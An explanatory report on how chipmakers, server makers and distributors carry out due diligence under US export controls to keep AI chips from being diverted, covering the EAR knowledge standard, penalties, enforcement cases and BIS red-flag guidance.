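# Due diligence by chipmakers, server makers and distributors against the diversion of AI chips

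## How AI chips are sold and who counts as the exporter

Due diligence against the diversion of AI chips is the checking that chipmakers, server makers and distributors do on their customers to keep chips under US export control from reaching buyers or countries that US law bars from having them. Diversion means moving a controlled item to a destination, user or use that its export authorisation does not cover. The chips at issue are the powerful processors that train and run large AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports of commercial goods, writes and enforces the rules, called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). However, the companies in the trade have the initial responsibility for judging whether a customer is what it claims to be. How much they must do to find out, and how far they are responsible for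 what happens after a sale, are in dispute.

Most advanced AI chips pass through several owners before they are used. Much of the dispute arises because the law places its main duties on whoever sends the chips across a border, and that is often not the company that designed them.

### From the chip designer to the tenant

A server in a Malaysian data centre might contain processors designed by Nvidia, the Californian company that dominates the market. According to its *2026 Annual Report* (2026), Nvidia relies on other companies to manufacture, assemble, package and test its products. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes the H200, an AI chip that features in much of the recent policy debate. Some of the work is moving to the United States, where TSMC now makes Nvidia chips in Arizona and the contract manufacturers Foxconn and Wistron are starting to assemble complete systems in Texas. Nvidia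 can track its products most easily at this stage. It places the orders, builds up stock ahead of demand and owns the finished product, so it can in principle account for every unit.

Server makers turn AI chips into usable machines by mounting them on boards with other processors and adding memory, networking, power and cooling. A common AI server holds eight graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that does most AI work. Larger systems fill a whole rack. Nvidia describes a liquid-cooled Blackwell design, from the generation after the H200, that joins 72 GPUs to 36 conventional processors. Some server makers, such as Dell, HPE and Supermicro, sell machines under their own brands. Others build to order for the big cloud companies, often in Taiwan or in plants that Taiwanese firms run elsewhere. In an ordinary sale, the server maker buys the chips, takes title to them and sells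 the finished machine to a customer it already has or finds later. The server maker's sales staff meet that customer, but Nvidia's staff may not.

In a variant of this arrangement, the cloud company buys from Nvidia itself and hires an integrator to assemble the system, so the integrator handles hardware it never owns. Both arrangements fit the distinction in NVIDIA's *Segment Information* between direct customers, who buy from the company, and indirect customers, who buy its products through a direct customer. Direct customers include server makers, distributors, integrators and some cloud companies. Indirect customers include neoclouds (newer, smaller cloud companies whose main business is renting out AI chips), ordinary businesses, public bodies and some large clouds.

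The direct customers are few and very large. One accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in the fiscal year to January 2026 and another for 14%, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Those shares are roughly $47 billion and $30 billion. If a direct customer is a server maker, its share covers machines for many different users. The published accounts also give little indication of where the hardware is. Nvidia reports that customers headquartered outside the United States accounted for 31% of its revenue, but a company based in one country may run its servers in another.

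Our server next goes to a distributor, say in Singapore. The distributor buys it from the server maker, takes title, perhaps stores it in a warehouse, and sells it to a local customer that companies further up the supply chain may not know. The distributor may keep the customer's name from its suppliers because they could use it to sell direct. Nvidia's annual report lists inventory held by distributors, server makers and other partners among the factors that can make its demand forecasts inaccurate. This concerns business planning, not export control, but it suggests that Nvidia has less exact information about its products once it has sold them.

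The customer in this example is a neocloud, which owns the server and rents out computing time on it. The neocloud installs the server in its own building or in space rented from a data centre operator, who supplies power and cooling but does not own the machines. The tenant who trains a model on the server owns none of it and can work remotely, possibly from a third country. The neocloud knows whom it bills, but the distributor and the server maker generally do not. Nvidia cannot identify the tenant from the original sale of the chips, which may have taken place two years before the tenant signed up.

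A chipmaker can know about some buyers beyond its direct customers. Nvidia's annual report names the neoclouds CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale as companies that are expanding on its hardware, and buyers of that size tend to deal with the chipmaker even if another company issues the invoice. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, was not an obscure customer either. It imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to a report from C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks. How much a chipmaker knows about a buyer varies greatly with the buyer's size, and it probably knows least about small orders that a reseller fills from stock.

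### How the export rules attach to a chip

The rules apply only to items that are "subject to the EAR". These include everything located in the United States, every item of US origin wherever it is, and certain foreign-made goods that contain US content or rely on US technology. The last category matters here because a chip made at a Taiwanese foundry may never enter the United States. The foreign direct product rule still covers it because its manufacture depends on US technology, and for advanced chips the rule applies worldwide.

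Being subject to the EAR does not by itself mean that a sale needs a licence. That depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. BIS sorts controlled goods by classification number. Advanced AI chips mostly fall under 3A090 and the computers that contain them under 4A090, so putting a chip into a server does not take it out of control. Destination comes next: the same server may need a licence for one country and none for another. Then there is the user. The Entity List names foreign parties to whom exports need a licence, which BIS usually refuses. For advanced chips the location of a company's headquarters counts as well. In guidance of 31 May 2026, which Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) summarises, BIS confirmed that subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a licence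 even when they operate outside China. (D:5 is the regulator's label for countries under a US arms embargo, China among them.)

These controls apply to the hardware "in perpetuity", according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's advisory for data centre operators, *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations*. A shipment out of the United States is an export. A shipment from one foreign country to another is a re-export, as defined in BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport*. A change in who holds the hardware or how it is used within a single foreign country is an in-country transfer. Any of the three can require a licence, so in principle BIS's rules cover the sale of a used server from one Malaysian company to another as well as the first shipment from California.

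Renting was long a gap in the export controls, since the tenant receives computing power and no goods. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes part of that gap. It requires a licence when the party shipping or transferring advanced chips knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) said the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting round the controls through data centres in third countries.

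### Exporter, re-exporter, consignee

Under the EAR, the exporter is the person in the United States who has the authority to determine and control the sending of the goods out of the country. US law has no "exporter of record", although shipping contracts often use the phrase. The exporter is often the US seller, according to Shipping Solutions, a vendor of export software. In what the trade calls a routed transaction, the foreign buyer arranges the shipping, and if that buyer takes on the licensing duties in writing, its agent in the United States becomes the exporter instead. BIS, then called the Bureau of Export Administration, wrote much of this scheme into the regulations in 2000 to make some party to every transaction clearly responsible.

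The exporter is therefore the company that controls the shipment, regardless of who designed the most valuable component or whose name is on it. Suppose Nvidia sells processors to a server maker in California, which builds a server and ships it to the Singapore distributor. Nvidia has made a domestic sale. The server maker is the exporter and has to apply for any licence the shipment needs. Now suppose the server maker is Taiwanese and takes delivery in Taiwan of chips that TSMC made there. Nothing has left the United States. The server maker is the re-exporter when it ships the finished server from Taiwan to Singapore, and the distributor is the re-exporter when it sends the server on to Malaysia. If Nvidia had shipped the processors to Taiwan from a US warehouse, it would have been the exporter of the processors but not of the server.

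The exporter is easier to identify when the chipmaker sells directly to the user. Nvidia told its investors that in February 2026 the US government licensed it to ship small quantities of the H200 to named customers in China, on condition that the chips first be inspected in the United States. The chips therefore travel from Taiwan to the United States and are then exported to China under Nvidia's own licence. In most of the trade outside China, chips do not go directly from the chipmaker to the user.

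A company that is neither the exporter nor the re-exporter still has duties. According to Greenberg Traurig, anyone, American or foreign, violates the EAR by proceeding with a transaction while knowing that a violation has occurred or will occur, and those who receive the goods have a responsibility to prevent their diversion. The liability of a chipmaker that does not export its chips itself therefore depends heavily on what the law means by knowledge.

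BIS regulations define several roles on the receiving side, and one company may hold more than one of them. The purchaser is the party abroad that enters into the deal. An intermediate consignee, typically a freight forwarder or a bank, takes possession of the goods as an agent to pass them on. The ultimate consignee is the principal party abroad that receives the goods, and it cannot be a forwarder. The end user is the party abroad that receives and finally uses them. In the example, the Singapore distributor could be both purchaser and ultimate consignee, and the neocloud could be the end user. The tenant does not clearly fit any of these definitions.

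The labels determine what the US government learns. Exporters file shipping data electronically, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *Who Is the Ultimate Consignee?* (2023) covers foreign resellers that refuse, for competitive reasons, to name their customers. The Bureau considers asking for the names a sign of due diligence. If the reseller declines, the US seller reports the reseller as ultimate consignee and ticks a box for "reseller/distributor". If the seller knows the final customer's country but not its name, it reports the country. If the shipment needs an export licence, the consignee must be the one on the licence. For shipments that need no licence, the official record can lawfully list a distributor without identifying the final customer.

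Until recently that covered a good part of the trade through South-East Asia. The November 2026 rule added licence requirements for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for qualifying US-headquartered recipients. BIS gave the risk of diversion as its reason.

False labels can also hide a diversion. In August 2025, US prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals who ran ALX Solutions, a small California company, with exporting advanced chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia. The complaint alleges, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, that the company's papers listed freight forwarders as ultimate consignees and that the money came from firms not listed as recipients.

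### The chip controls since October 2022

BIS first restricted advanced AI chips for China in October 2022. A year later it extended the controls to more chips and countries and put two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries on the Entity List, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* records. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up a worldwide licensing system, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026. In April 2025 the US government halted sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to meet the earlier limits, but it allowed them again three months later. Since January 2026 BIS has considered licences for the stronger H200 and comparable chips case by case instead of presuming refusal. Baker McKenzie's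 *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include testing in the United States and checks on customers. The policy excludes Nvidia's newer, faster chips. As of December 2026, a seller with a licence may ship H200-class chips to ten approved Chinese customers, though China restricts their import. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of such products to China in the quarter to 25 October and has since stopped shipping them without explaining why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

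### Three views of the seller's duty

BIS holds that if something about a deal looks wrong, the seller must find out why before shipping. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster read the agency's recent guidance and the prosecutions as extending that expectation to intermediaries, who should recognise and raise suspicious activity and possibly report it.

The sellers say they comply with the law, screen their customers and turn away those who fail. They argue that they cannot police a whole chain of resale, especially for goods they no longer own.

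Critics argue that sellers gain from not checking where their chips end up, because they receive the revenue at the time of sale while the harm from a diverted chip falls on others. Some want sellers' duties to continue after delivery, and C4ADS calls for meaningful checks on end users after the sale and for companies to treat compliance as an ongoing obligation.

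## What a seller is treated as knowing under US export law

A chipmaker that exports nothing itself can still break US export law, but mostly in ways that depend on what it knew about where the chips would go next. A server maker that ships the chips abroad can break the law unknowingly, though the consequences depend largely on what it knew. All sides in the dispute over the seller's duty rely on the same few provisions.

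### The definition of knowledge

In section 772.1 of the EAR, BIS defines knowledge to include both "positive knowledge that the circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur" and "an awareness of a high probability" that it exists or will arise. A sales manager who has read an email saying that a customer will send its servers on to Shenzhen has positive knowledge. A manager who has seen no such email, but has realised from the customer's behaviour that the servers will very probably go there, also has knowledge under this definition.

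The rest of the definition allows awareness to be inferred from other evidence, since few people write down that they suspected a customer. It can be inferred from "conscious disregard of facts known to a person", as when the manager sees the warning signs and ships anyway. It can also be inferred from "willful avoidance of facts", as when the manager tells a colleague to stop asking the customer where the servers are going.

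The definition gives no figure for a "high probability". Its wording implies that someone must have been aware of something, so carelessness alone is not enough. However, it also treats "reason to know" and "reason to believe" as variants of "know", and lawyers often use those phrases for what a sensible person would have concluded from the facts. In 2004 BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard to the definition and replacing "high probability" with "more likely than not". Under the proposal, a seller that honestly missed an obvious problem could have counted as knowing about it. BIS did not adopt the change, and the regulations still use the older language. That language dates from 1996, according to NYU's Compliance & Enforcement blog, and uses the same concept as US anti-bribery law, which applies it to companies whose agents pay bribes for them.

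### Wilful blindness in the criminal courts

The EAR definition resembles the criminal-law doctrine of wilful blindness but is broader. The leading statement of the doctrine comes from a patent case, the Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). A Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech had copied a deep fryer made by the French company SEB, then asked a lawyer to check for conflicting patents without mentioning the copying. The Court had to decide whether the subsidiary knew that it was leading others to infringe a patent.

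The Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that induced patent infringement requires knowledge, and that wilful blindness can count as knowledge (Jones Day, *Global-Tech v. SEB*, 2011). A defendant is wilfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The Court rejected the lower court's weaker standard, "deliberate indifference to a known risk" (Arner, *A Summary of the Supreme Court's Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A*, 2011). The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) notes that the Court had never before held that wilful blindness can stand in for actual knowledge, and suggests that the test might apply to every federal crime that involves knowledge.

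Under *Global-Tech*, the government must prove both that the seller believed a fact was highly probable and that the seller deliberately avoided confirming it. Under the EAR, awareness of a high probability is enough by itself, and avoidance is only one kind of evidence for it. Suppose a distributor's manager sees that the delivery address belongs to a freight forwarder, concludes that the chips are probably going to China, and ships them anyway. BIS could find knowledge because the manager consciously disregarded a known fact, but a prosecutor relying on wilful blindness would have no deliberate act of avoidance to point to. Neither test covers a seller who was careless but suspected nothing, because both depend on what the person actually believed.

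### Violations with and without knowledge

BIS often does not need to prove knowledge to impose a civil penalty. Section 764.2(a) of its *Enforcement and Protective Measures* forbids any transaction contrary to the regulations and contains no state-of-mind requirement. General Prohibition One, which forbids sending a controlled item abroad without the licence required for its destination, has no such requirement either. Lawyers call this strict liability. A federal appeals court accepted it for civil export penalties in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), under an earlier statute. A server maker that misclassifies a machine and ships it to China without the required licence has therefore committed a violation, even if the mistake was honest.

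General Prohibition Ten prohibits going ahead with a transaction despite knowing that a violation has occurred, is about to occur or is intended. BIS's *General prohibitions and determination of applicability* extends the ban to anyone who sells, buys, finances, stores, transports, uses or services the item, not just exporters. Section 764.2(e) makes much the same conduct punishable. Both provisions can apply to a chipmaker that sold its processors inside the United States, a bank that lent against a shipment or an engineer who repairs a diverted server.

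The prohibition still applies to an item after it is sold. A server maker that learns two years later that its machines are in China without a licence may not repair them or sell the customer a service contract for them. However, General Prohibition Ten does not require the company to look for its machines, and the EAR imposes no general duty to report a diversion. A person who learns of a violation "may" notify BIS's enforcement office. But a company that has made a statement to the government about a shipment must correct it once the company receives information that would lead "a reasonably prudent person" to know that a material fact has changed. On this point the regulations use the objective standard that BIS failed to introduce in 2004.

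The end-use controls also depend on knowledge. General Prohibition Five forbids anyone to "knowingly" supply an item, without a licence, for a use or to a user that part 744 of the EAR prohibits. The prohibited uses include weapons of mass destruction and, in China and certain other countries, military intelligence. The end-use controls are called catch-all controls because they can cover an item that would otherwise need no licence.

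Criminal violations require wilfulness, which means, roughly, that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. Knowledge in the EAR concerns facts, so a person can know that servers are going to China and sincerely believe that the law allows it. Prosecutors do not necessarily have to show that the defendant knew the exact rule. Arent Fox's *ITAR Criminal Violations*, a review mainly of arms-export cases, cites a 2005 decision, *United States v. Quinn*, in which the court agreed that defendants need only have known that their conduct was unlawful, not that a licensing requirement existed. A court later vacated that decision on other grounds. In another case, a federal appeals court found a defendant's "obvious disregard" for known legal duties more than sufficient to show wilfulness.

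### Penalties

The maximum civil penalty is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to BIS's *Penalties*. Twice the transaction value is the higher limit for any transaction above about $187,000, which includes most sales of AI servers. The fixed amount normally rises with inflation each year. It did not rise in 2026 because a government shutdown had prevented publication of the October 2025 price data needed for the calculation, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026).

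A criminal conviction carries a fine of up to $1 million per violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. A separate federal statute allows fines of up to twice the gain from an offence, so a company may pay far more than $1 million. BIS can also deny a company its export privileges, which bars it from taking part in any transaction subject to the EAR and bars others from joining it in an export transaction. For a server maker that depends on US chips, losing these privileges could be worse than a fine.

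### Whether a seller has to ask

US export law does not generally require sellers to investigate their customers. In the "Know Your Customer" guidance attached to the EAR, BIS tells exporters that they have "no affirmative duty" to verify what a customer says unless there are red flags or a specific rule requires it. A red flag is a fact suggesting that the goods may go to a forbidden user, use or place. A seller that receives information containing a red flag must look into it. The seller may go ahead if it finds a satisfactory explanation; otherwise, it should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, usually in a licence application. In BIS's view, a seller that ships without resolving the red flag risks being treated as having known of a violation.

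The guidance also states that it "does not change or interpret the EAR". The duty to inquire therefore works largely through the definition of knowledge. If a seller fails to ask about a red flag, that failure becomes evidence that it knew or was avoiding finding out. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* (2025) reports that BIS may also treat poor due diligence as an aggravating factor when it sets a penalty.

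A seller's duty to investigate covers red flags in information that "comes to your firm," so a seller that collects little information about its customers will see fewer red flags than one that collects a lot. BIS limits this advantage by forbidding what it calls self-blinding. A company must not cut off information that would reach it in the normal course of business, for instance by telling its sales staff to keep customers from discussing the final destination. Declining to build a new system for gathering information is not obviously the same as cutting off an existing flow, and much of the disagreement between sellers and their critics is about this distinction.

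It can also be unclear whose knowledge counts as the company's. Export Law Blog, discussing charges against Amplifier Research, complained that neither the definition of knowledge nor section 764.2 explains when a company, rather than an employee, knows something. BIS partly answers this in its guidance, which says that an employee's knowledge can count as the firm's and that a firm without procedures for passing such knowledge to senior staff may be self-blinding. BIS does not address cases where two employees each know part of a suspicious set of facts and neither has any reason to worry.

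BIS can also try to put companies on notice by publishing what it believes. In May 2025 it announced that Chinese-made advanced chips, including certain models of Huawei's Ascend, had probably been designed or produced in violation of US controls. Using one anywhere in the world could therefore breach General Prohibition Ten. Hughes Hubbard (2025) saw this and related notices as preparation for enforcement cases based on awareness of a high probability. The same month BIS warned that cloud providers might use US chips to train AI models for Chinese companies in ways that support weapons or military intelligence. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* (2025) concluded that this warning might in some cases let BIS treat companies as having knowledge.

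The notice about Huawei seems the stronger basis for a case, since a company that has read it can recognise the chip by its model number. A seller learns much less about any one customer from a general warning about cloud providers. According to Morrison Foerster, a seller would still face two questions: whether the chips will train models for a party based in China, and whether the seller knows that those models will serve a prohibited use. The firm considers a yes to the first a red flag relevant to the second.

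### One sale under three states of information

Suppose in 2024 a Californian server maker sold 50 AI servers for $15 million to a distributor in Singapore, which sent them on to China. At the time, the servers needed an export licence for China but not for Singapore.

In one version of the sale, nothing looks wrong. The distributor has traded for years, names a local customer with a suitable data centre and signs a statement that the servers will stay there. The server maker has no knowledge of a violation, so General Prohibition Ten does not apply and it has committed no crime. It still faces some risk of civil liability, depending on when the distributor decided to sell to China. If the distributor decided only after delivery, the server maker's export was lawful and the distributor's re-export was not. If the distributor planned to sell to China from the start, BIS could argue that China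 was the ultimate destination and that the server maker had unknowingly made an unlicensed export. The server maker could reply that BIS's own guidance entitled it to rely on the distributor's word.

Now suppose the papers are the same, but an engineer at the server maker reports that the named data centre doesn't have enough electrical power to run the servers. The sales manager suspects the servers are going to China, tells the engineer to drop the subject and ships them. BIS can infer that the manager was aware of a high probability that they were going there, which makes this a knowing violation. The civil penalty could reach $30 million if BIS treats the sale as a single transaction. The manager's instruction is also the kind of deliberate act that *Global-Tech* requires, so a criminal case is possible if prosecutors can show wilfulness. The case would be much weaker if the engineer's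 report had sat unread in a shared folder. BIS could call that a failure of compliance procedures, but it would be hard to show that anyone consciously disregarded the report.

Finally, suppose the distributor tells the sales manager the buyer is in Shanghai, and the manager files export papers naming Singapore as the final destination. The manager has actual knowledge, and BIS can add charges of evasion and making a false statement. The false filing is also good evidence of wilfulness. The company faces criminal fines as well as the civil penalty, the manager faces up to 20 years in prison, and both could lose their export privileges.

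The company that designed the processors exported nothing and is probably not liable in any of these versions unless the information reached its own staff.

### Seagate and Cadence

Two cases involving other products show how the standard applies to large companies. Seagate, a US maker of hard disk drives, knew it was selling to Huawei. In August 2020 BIS tightened the foreign direct product rule to cover more foreign-made goods supplied to Huawei, which was already on the Entity List. Seagate's two main competitors stopped selling drives to Huawei, but Seagate continued. By September 2021 it had sold Huawei more than 7.4 million drives for over $1.1 billion.

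BIS alleged 429 violations, saying that Seagate had misread the rule by considering only the last stage of its manufacturing process when the rule also covered earlier stages. Seagate said it had believed its sales were lawful, but because this was a civil case, BIS did not have to prove that Seagate knew it was breaking the law. In April 2023 Seagate agreed to undergo audits and pay $300 million, then the largest penalty BIS had imposed in a standalone case. The legal maximum, twice the value of the sales, would have been more than $2.2 billion. The case shows how much misreading the rules can cost, but it offers little guidance on hidden customers because Seagate knew where its drives were going.

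Cadence Design Systems, a US company that sells software and hardware for designing chips, supplied China's National University of Defense Technology. BIS put the university on the Entity List in February 2015 over supercomputers believed to support nuclear weapons work. According to the US Justice Department, employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary continued to supply the university under the name Central South CAD Center. A sales chief in China told colleagues to use that name in English and to write the university's name only in Chinese characters.

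In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls and to pay more than $140 million in criminal and civil penalties. Prosecutors said the employees involved had hidden the true customer from others at Cadence, including its export compliance staff. The company was still criminally liable for what those employees knew and did. A chip seller whose sales staff know who the real buyer is therefore does not have a complete defence just because its compliance department knows nothing of the scheme.

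### TSMC, Sophgo and the foundry rule

A foundry such as TSMC makes chips to other companies' designs, and it may not know what a design is for. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found that TSMC had made a key part of Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C AI processors, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026). US controls had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. The committee says that Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, ordered about $500 million of wafers as if for its own products and diverted them to Huawei. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei.

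TSMC's liability would depend partly on what Sophgo told it and what it could see for itself. The committee's letter of 6 August 2026 still describes a $1 billion penalty against TSMC as potential. The maximum civil penalty BIS could impose for those sales is twice the reported value of the wafers, which comes to $1 billion.

BIS had already given foundries a red flag meant to catch such orders, covering chips with high-bandwidth memory (a fast memory used in AI processors) and more than 50 billion transistors. In the preamble to a January 2025 rule, BIS (2025) explained why this had not been enough. Chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed the control threshold, and a customer could misstate a chip's performance. The foundry might be unable to check, because contracts could prevent it from analysing the customer's design file, and performance is hard to judge from the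 file anyway. The customer could also have another company package the chip into a more powerful product.

The new rule, usually called the foundry due diligence rule, reverses the default by requiring a foundry or a packaging and testing company to presume that any logic chip it exports, if made with roughly 16-nanometre technology or better, is a controlled AI chip designed for data centres. The company therefore needs a licence to export the chip anywhere in the world unless it can overcome the presumption.

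One way to overcome the presumption is to show that the chip's designer is approved or "authorised". BIS approves designers on application. Authorised designers, which the rule accepts temporarily, must be headquartered in Taiwan or certain allied countries, have no parent company based in China, and give the foundry information that it passes on to BIS. Another way is to show that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, provided that either the foundry packages it outside China or a BIS-approved company packages it. As a Chinese company, Sophgo could not have qualified as an authorised designer. TSMC would have needed a licence or a confirmed transistor count, whatever Sophgo told it about the chip's purpose.

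For these chips, the outcome no longer depends on whether the foundry suspected its customer. This is easier to arrange for foundries than for distributors, because a foundry knows which manufacturing process it used, and it or the packaging company can count the transistors. A distributor has no comparable way to measure where a server will be next year.

The foundry rule's legal position became uncertain in May 2025, when BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which had introduced the worldwide licence requirement on which the foundry rule depends. The House Select Committee on China warned that foundries might conclude that neither rule bound them, although it believed that TSMC and others were still complying. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) states that the foundry rule remained in effect. BIS treated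 the rule as in effect in April 2026, when its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gave designers in Taiwan and allied countries until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval and keep their authorised status.

The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, had asked BIS either to confirm in guidance that the licence requirement still applied or to re-establish it separately when it formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. Since the partial rescission in November 2026, the foundry rule's force has depended on whether the worldwide licence requirement survived.

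## The regulator's view: sellers must look for warning signs and resolve them

BIS wants the seller to stop a suspicious sale because the seller is often the only party who can spot it. When an order needs no licence, no official reviews it beforehand. Sales staff know what the customer asked for, how it plans to pay and whether it wants help installing the machines, so they can tell when a purchase makes no commercial sense. In *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, the "Know Your Customer" guidance attached to the EAR, BIS calls industry's role a "front line of defense" against unlawful exports. Sellers with doubts about an order are supposed to hold it until they have resolved them.

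### The standing guidance

The guidance dates from 1996. A seller that finds a red flag must ask about it, then review everything it knows before deciding whether to ship, refuse the order or consult BIS.

The oldest red flags on BIS's list are easy to spot. For example, a small bakery orders several sophisticated lasers, a buyer offers cash for equipment that companies normally finance, or a customer turns down routine installation and training or gives a freight forwarder as the final destination. BIS has since lengthened the list to 29 entries, although it has suspended the last, on part-ownership by listed companies, until November 2026. Many of the newer entries require some knowledge of the customer's history. They include a new customer whose senior managers overlap with those of a company on the Entity List, and a request to repair or upgrade a machine when the seller has reason to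 think that nobody obtained the licence it needed. The repair entry is about the closest the list comes to a duty after delivery, and it applies only if someone asks for the work.

One of the newer entries mentions advanced computing items. An order raises a red flag if the seller cannot tell who will ultimately own or use the goods, particularly where sellers would normally know. BIS's example is a distributor with no factory that orders chipmaking equipment. It is less clear how this applies to AI servers, because distributors buy them for stock and often don't disclose their customers' names. A server maker could lawfully name only the distributor in its shipping data and still have a red flag to resolve.

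BIS tells companies, "Do not put on blinders that prevent the learning of relevant information." Ignorance does not protect a company that has a policy of avoiding bad news, and BIS will usually treat the policy as an aggravating factor in an enforcement case.

The advice to consult BIS and wait is useful only if BIS responds in reasonable time. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), an analysis for the think tank CSIS, describes the Commerce Department as emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry. A seller that waits for an answer may lose the order to a competitor that did not ask.

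### Letters about particular buyers

BIS also warns companies about particular buyers. In early 2024 it began writing to companies whose products had turned up in Russian missiles, drones and other equipment. The letters listed 700 foreign suppliers that BIS said were buying such products and sending them to Russia, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Suggests Exporters Use New Screening Database to Minimize Russia Risks* (2024). That July, BIS (2024) published guidance on four kinds of warning and what a company must do when it receives each one.

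A "supplier list" letter names foreign parties that appear, based on commercial trade data, to be diverting goods. The recipient may never have dealt with any of them. It should check any transaction with a listed party for red flags and resolve those it finds, but it may still sell to that party if it finds none. BIS also encouraged sellers of the 50 types of goods that Russia most wants for its weapons to check buyers against a public website that names companies shipping such goods to Russia. The UK-based Open-Source Centre runs the website.

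In a Project Guardian request, BIS asks a company to watch for a particular party or for inquiries about a particular product. If either appears, BIS wants the company to refuse or at least suspend the order and call the local BIS enforcement office.

BIS sends a "red flag" letter to tell a company that an existing customer may have illegally passed on the same type of item that the company sold it before. The company should then find positive evidence that the customer has stopped, and the customer's promise alone would probably not be enough. If the company decides to ship, it should keep records of what it learned, how it checked and why it was satisfied. BIS regards both this letter and a Guardian request as notice of a high probability that a violation may occur. The EAR's definition of knowledge uses similar wording, so a recipient that ships without resolving the warning will find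 it hard to argue that it did not know.

An "is informed" letter creates a licence requirement for its recipient, covering the items, parties or activities that BIS specifies. Shipping without the licence is a violation, even if the recipient is convinced that the customer is honest.

BIS will treat shipping despite an unresolved warning as an aggravating factor. If a company volunteers information in response to a Guardian request, BIS will count that in its favour, even in a later case about something else.

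Matthew Axelrod, then the head of export enforcement at BIS, presented the warnings as a way to help exporters screen their customers, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Export Diversion Risk Guidance from BIS*. WilmerHale's *BIS Sets Higher KYC Standards for Companies and Universities* (2024) treated the guidance as raising the standard. Both descriptions seem right, since a company that receives a name can screen for it but can no longer claim to be unaware of it. BIS wrote the guidance with Russia in mind but does not limit the letters to Russia, so it could send a server maker a red flag letter about a distributor in Malaysia.

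### The May 2025 guidance on AI chips

On 13 May 2025, BIS published *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which lists eleven new red flags and seven recommended checks.

One red flag is a customer that received no advanced AI chips before October 2022, when the controls began. Another is a customer that did receive them and whose purchases then rose significantly. BIS does not explain its reasoning, but Chinese buyers cut off in October 2022 would have needed intermediaries, which would appear as new or suddenly larger customers. Worldwide demand for AI chips also soared after 2022, so together these flags cover almost every neocloud and probably most large buyers of any kind.

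A larger group of warning signs concerns addresses. The seller may not know where the chips will be delivered or installed. The customer may order far more chips than one person could use but give only a home address. The supposed end user's address may belong to a law office, a virtual office or a shipping company. The consignee may be a business with no obvious need for AI servers, such as a mail centre or a freight forwarder. BIS also treats a purchaser's address as a warning sign if it is in a country for which the chips need a licence.

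Other flags concern who the customer is. The customer may have almost no online presence, or its English website may differ suspiciously from the version in another language. It may share an address, or nearly so, with a party on a US government blacklist. The seller may be unable to establish whether the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. If the parent is Chinese, the chips need a licence wherever the subsidiary is, as BIS (2026) confirmed a year later.

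BIS also treats it as a red flag if the data centre does not or cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the hardware.

The last red flag is a cloud provider that does not or cannot confirm that it has no users headquartered in China. Renting computing power to a Chinese company was still lawful in itself at the time, because BIS had held since 2009 that such services fell outside the EAR, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The provider's answer therefore mattered mainly as a clue to whether the end-use controls applied.

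The seven checks are for new customers and cloud providers, especially those outside a group of mostly allied countries. The seller should:

- check when the customer was incorporated, and in particular whether that was after October 2022;
- trace its ownership to see whether a parent is based in China or another embargoed country;
- ask whether the order fits the customer's line of business and stated use;
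- tell the customer, before doing business, that US controls apply to the goods and which destinations need a licence;
- obtain an end-use certificate that names all the parties and the intended use, and in which the customer promises not to supply the chips for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction;
- obtain a written attestation from the data centre that the end user may operate there and that the site can run the servers;
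- find out whether the data centre can power more than 10 megawatts of AI servers.

BIS calls it a best practice to visit the data centre or send an independent auditor to confirm the attestation. It wants extra scrutiny of sites of 10 megawatts or more because they could give a Chinese company enough computing power to train AI models for military or intelligence purposes.

BIS separately lists what else a seller might ask of a customer. The customer can state whether it will use the chips itself, hold them in stock, rent out their computing power or resell them, and to whom. It can also promise to pass the EAR's requirements on to its own customers. The seller should then look for inconsistencies, such as a telephone number from the wrong country. A customer's refusal to sign may itself be a red flag.

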